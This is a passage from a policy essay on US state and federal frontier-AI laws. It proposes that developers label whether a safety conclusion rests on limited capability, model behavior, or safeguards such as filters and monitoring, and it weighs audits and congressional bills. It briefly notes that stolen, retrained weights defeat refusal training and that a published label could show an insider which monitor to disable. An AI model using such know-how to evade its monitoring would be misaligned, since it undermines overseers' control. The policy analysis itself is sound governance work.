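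Legislators could avoid much of this dispute by asking developers to name the measures a conclusion depends on and say when those measures would stop working. A developer might write: "This conclusion depends on refusal training and an output filter. Neither would stop someone who stole the weights and retrained the model." This disclosure is equally useful whether the reader classifies refusal training as model behavior or as a mitigation.

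A more general objection is that any fixed scheme will become outdated. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, writing that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (the message appears in the Assembly committee's analysis).

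The three labels don't cover deference arguments, in which a developer says a model is safe because another model found no problem. Developers may make this argument more often as AI systems do more of the checking. Anthropic, for example, relied partly on Claude's own review of transcripts when it searched for past incidents.

But an AI adviser's verdict is evidence for a reason, not a separate reason, and a reader can still ask whether the adviser thinks the new model can't do harm, won't do it, or would be stopped. These three claims depend less on current technology than a threshold such as 10^26 operations does, and they would have made sense for earlier models too. The list of safeguards under "mitigations" will change, which is another reason to let developers name the measures themselves.

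Bailey's argument is therefore stronger against a detailed statutory form than against a duty to explain. Requiring a label does not prescribe any test, threshold or safeguard, and it adds to the transparency he supports. Legislators could also leave the format to an agency that can revise it, such as New York's AI office.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the wider problem as an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later decisions. A record of what conclusions depended on would add to that evidence. For example, legislators in 2028 could check whether conclusions that depended on behavior had failed more often than those that depended on filters. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also warn that early choices, including how detailed a framework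 must be, will affect how California manages risk for years, which is a reason to test the wording of a label before making it permanent.

### Secrecy, pressure and other costs

Developers will object that a label could help attackers by revealing that only a filter blocks dangerous answers. The danger depends on how much detail the label contains. Details of the filter's blind spots would help an attacker, but anyone the filter has blocked already knows it exists. Anthropic and OpenAI publish at least the fact that they use filters.

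The objection is stronger for unreleased models. If a developer stated publicly that only monitoring makes an internal model acceptable, a thief would learn that the model is worth stealing, and an insider would learn which system to disable. For these models, large frontier developers could put the label in the confidential summaries they send to the states instead of publishing it.

Labels could also give companies a reason to present their models as weak. Customers and regulators would probably find "depends on limited ability" the most reassuring label. Holden Karnofsky described the same pressure under Anthropic's old thresholds. A labeling duty would need to make companies describe how hard their testers tried, or it could make careless capability testing more attractive.

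Writing the label should take little extra work, because a developer that has assessed its model properly already knows what its conclusion depends on. If the developer doesn't know, trying to write the label will expose that gap in the assessment. The legal risk is probably a bigger burden than the work, since a label is one more statement that a prosecutor could call misleading. The good-faith exception in both state laws would protect reasonable mistakes.

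Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for light-touch rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation. He also expects any federal bill to need the approval of an administration that wants light regulation. A labeling duty is among the lighter options because it doesn't forbid any model or delay its release, though a critic who wants fewer rules could still see it as an additional rule.

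Other critics would call a labeling requirement far too little. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organizations argued in a letter to the Senate that transparency will fall short without binding federal standards that the government sets (ARI, 2026). They are right that a label does not improve a weak filter. A developer could accurately write "depends on our output filter" however poor the filter is.

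Binding standards would still need something like the label, because a government setting a minimum has to decide whether a given model must meet a standard for testing its abilities, measuring its behavior or protecting its safeguards against attack. The political risk is that legislators might adopt the label as an easy substitute for the standards.

### Could auditors supply the label instead?

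An independent auditor has less reason than the developer to present the model favorably. According to the Assembly committee, an earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law now has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

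Illinois went further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds it very similar to the California and New York laws apart from its audit requirement. Large frontier developers must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

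The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted copies of what the developer published. The auditor's report covers whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, the developer's internal controls and the audit's methods. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

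The audit tests compliance with the law's section on frameworks and reports, which doesn't require a developer to say what its conclusion depends on. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to use a filter on its most capable models. The auditor could confirm that the filter exists and that a committee reviewed it, and report substantial compliance. The auditor would know that the low-risk conclusion depends on the filter but would have no duty to say so in the report.

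Annual audits would also be slower than labels. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. An annual audit of a company releasing models at that pace would describe the basis for some models only after newer ones had replaced them, while the developer can attach a label on the day of release.

Auditors are better placed to check a label than to write it. If Illinois added a labeling duty to the section that the auditor examines, the auditor would have to confirm that the label was there and could compare it with the unredacted test results. The label could be a field in the risk summaries, which the engrossed text requires developers to provide in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims".

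The auditor's independence would affect how much such a check is worth. Under the engrossed text, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the government accredit and supervise private verifiers and, in the final phase, assign one to each type of risk. That arrangement would suit labels well, because the basis often differs by risk. But ARI doesn't want verifiers to replace officials. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* insists that the government keep the power to act when private assurance fails.

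Some audits may begin before 2028. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a White House plan that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). The White House says the companies will hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). That is about a year before the Illinois audits start, and these auditors could record what each conclusion depends on. But the commitments are only "morally binding", so a regulator could not use them to demand that record.

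### The bills in Congress

Congress had three major frontier AI proposals before it in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in who tests the models and how much the government decides.

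| Proposal | Who tests the models | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding safety standards, but it can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Whether to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The safety standards, and whether to block a release |

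The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. That version included model cards, risk-management frameworks and independent audits, and a developer's duties depended on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The main provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe do not include a labeling duty, but a label would be useful under all three proposals. It would matter most under the MONITOR Act, which requires an official to approve a release. If the official approved a model because of its filter, the approval could state that condition, and the developer would have to get a new decision before removing the filter. An approval without a stated reason would be harder to revisit when circumstances changed.

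Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators could find out for themselves what a conclusion depends on, so the regulator would need the label less, though the public would still need it. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and, separately, require a specified level of human oversight. A developer that had based its conclusion on its model's limited ability would then face a different kind of rule from one that had based its conclusion on monitoring.

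Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and only one Republican backs it. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California, New York or Illinois could adopt a labeling requirement first and keep it if one of these bills passed, unless the federal task force on state AI laws persuaded a court to strike the requirement down.
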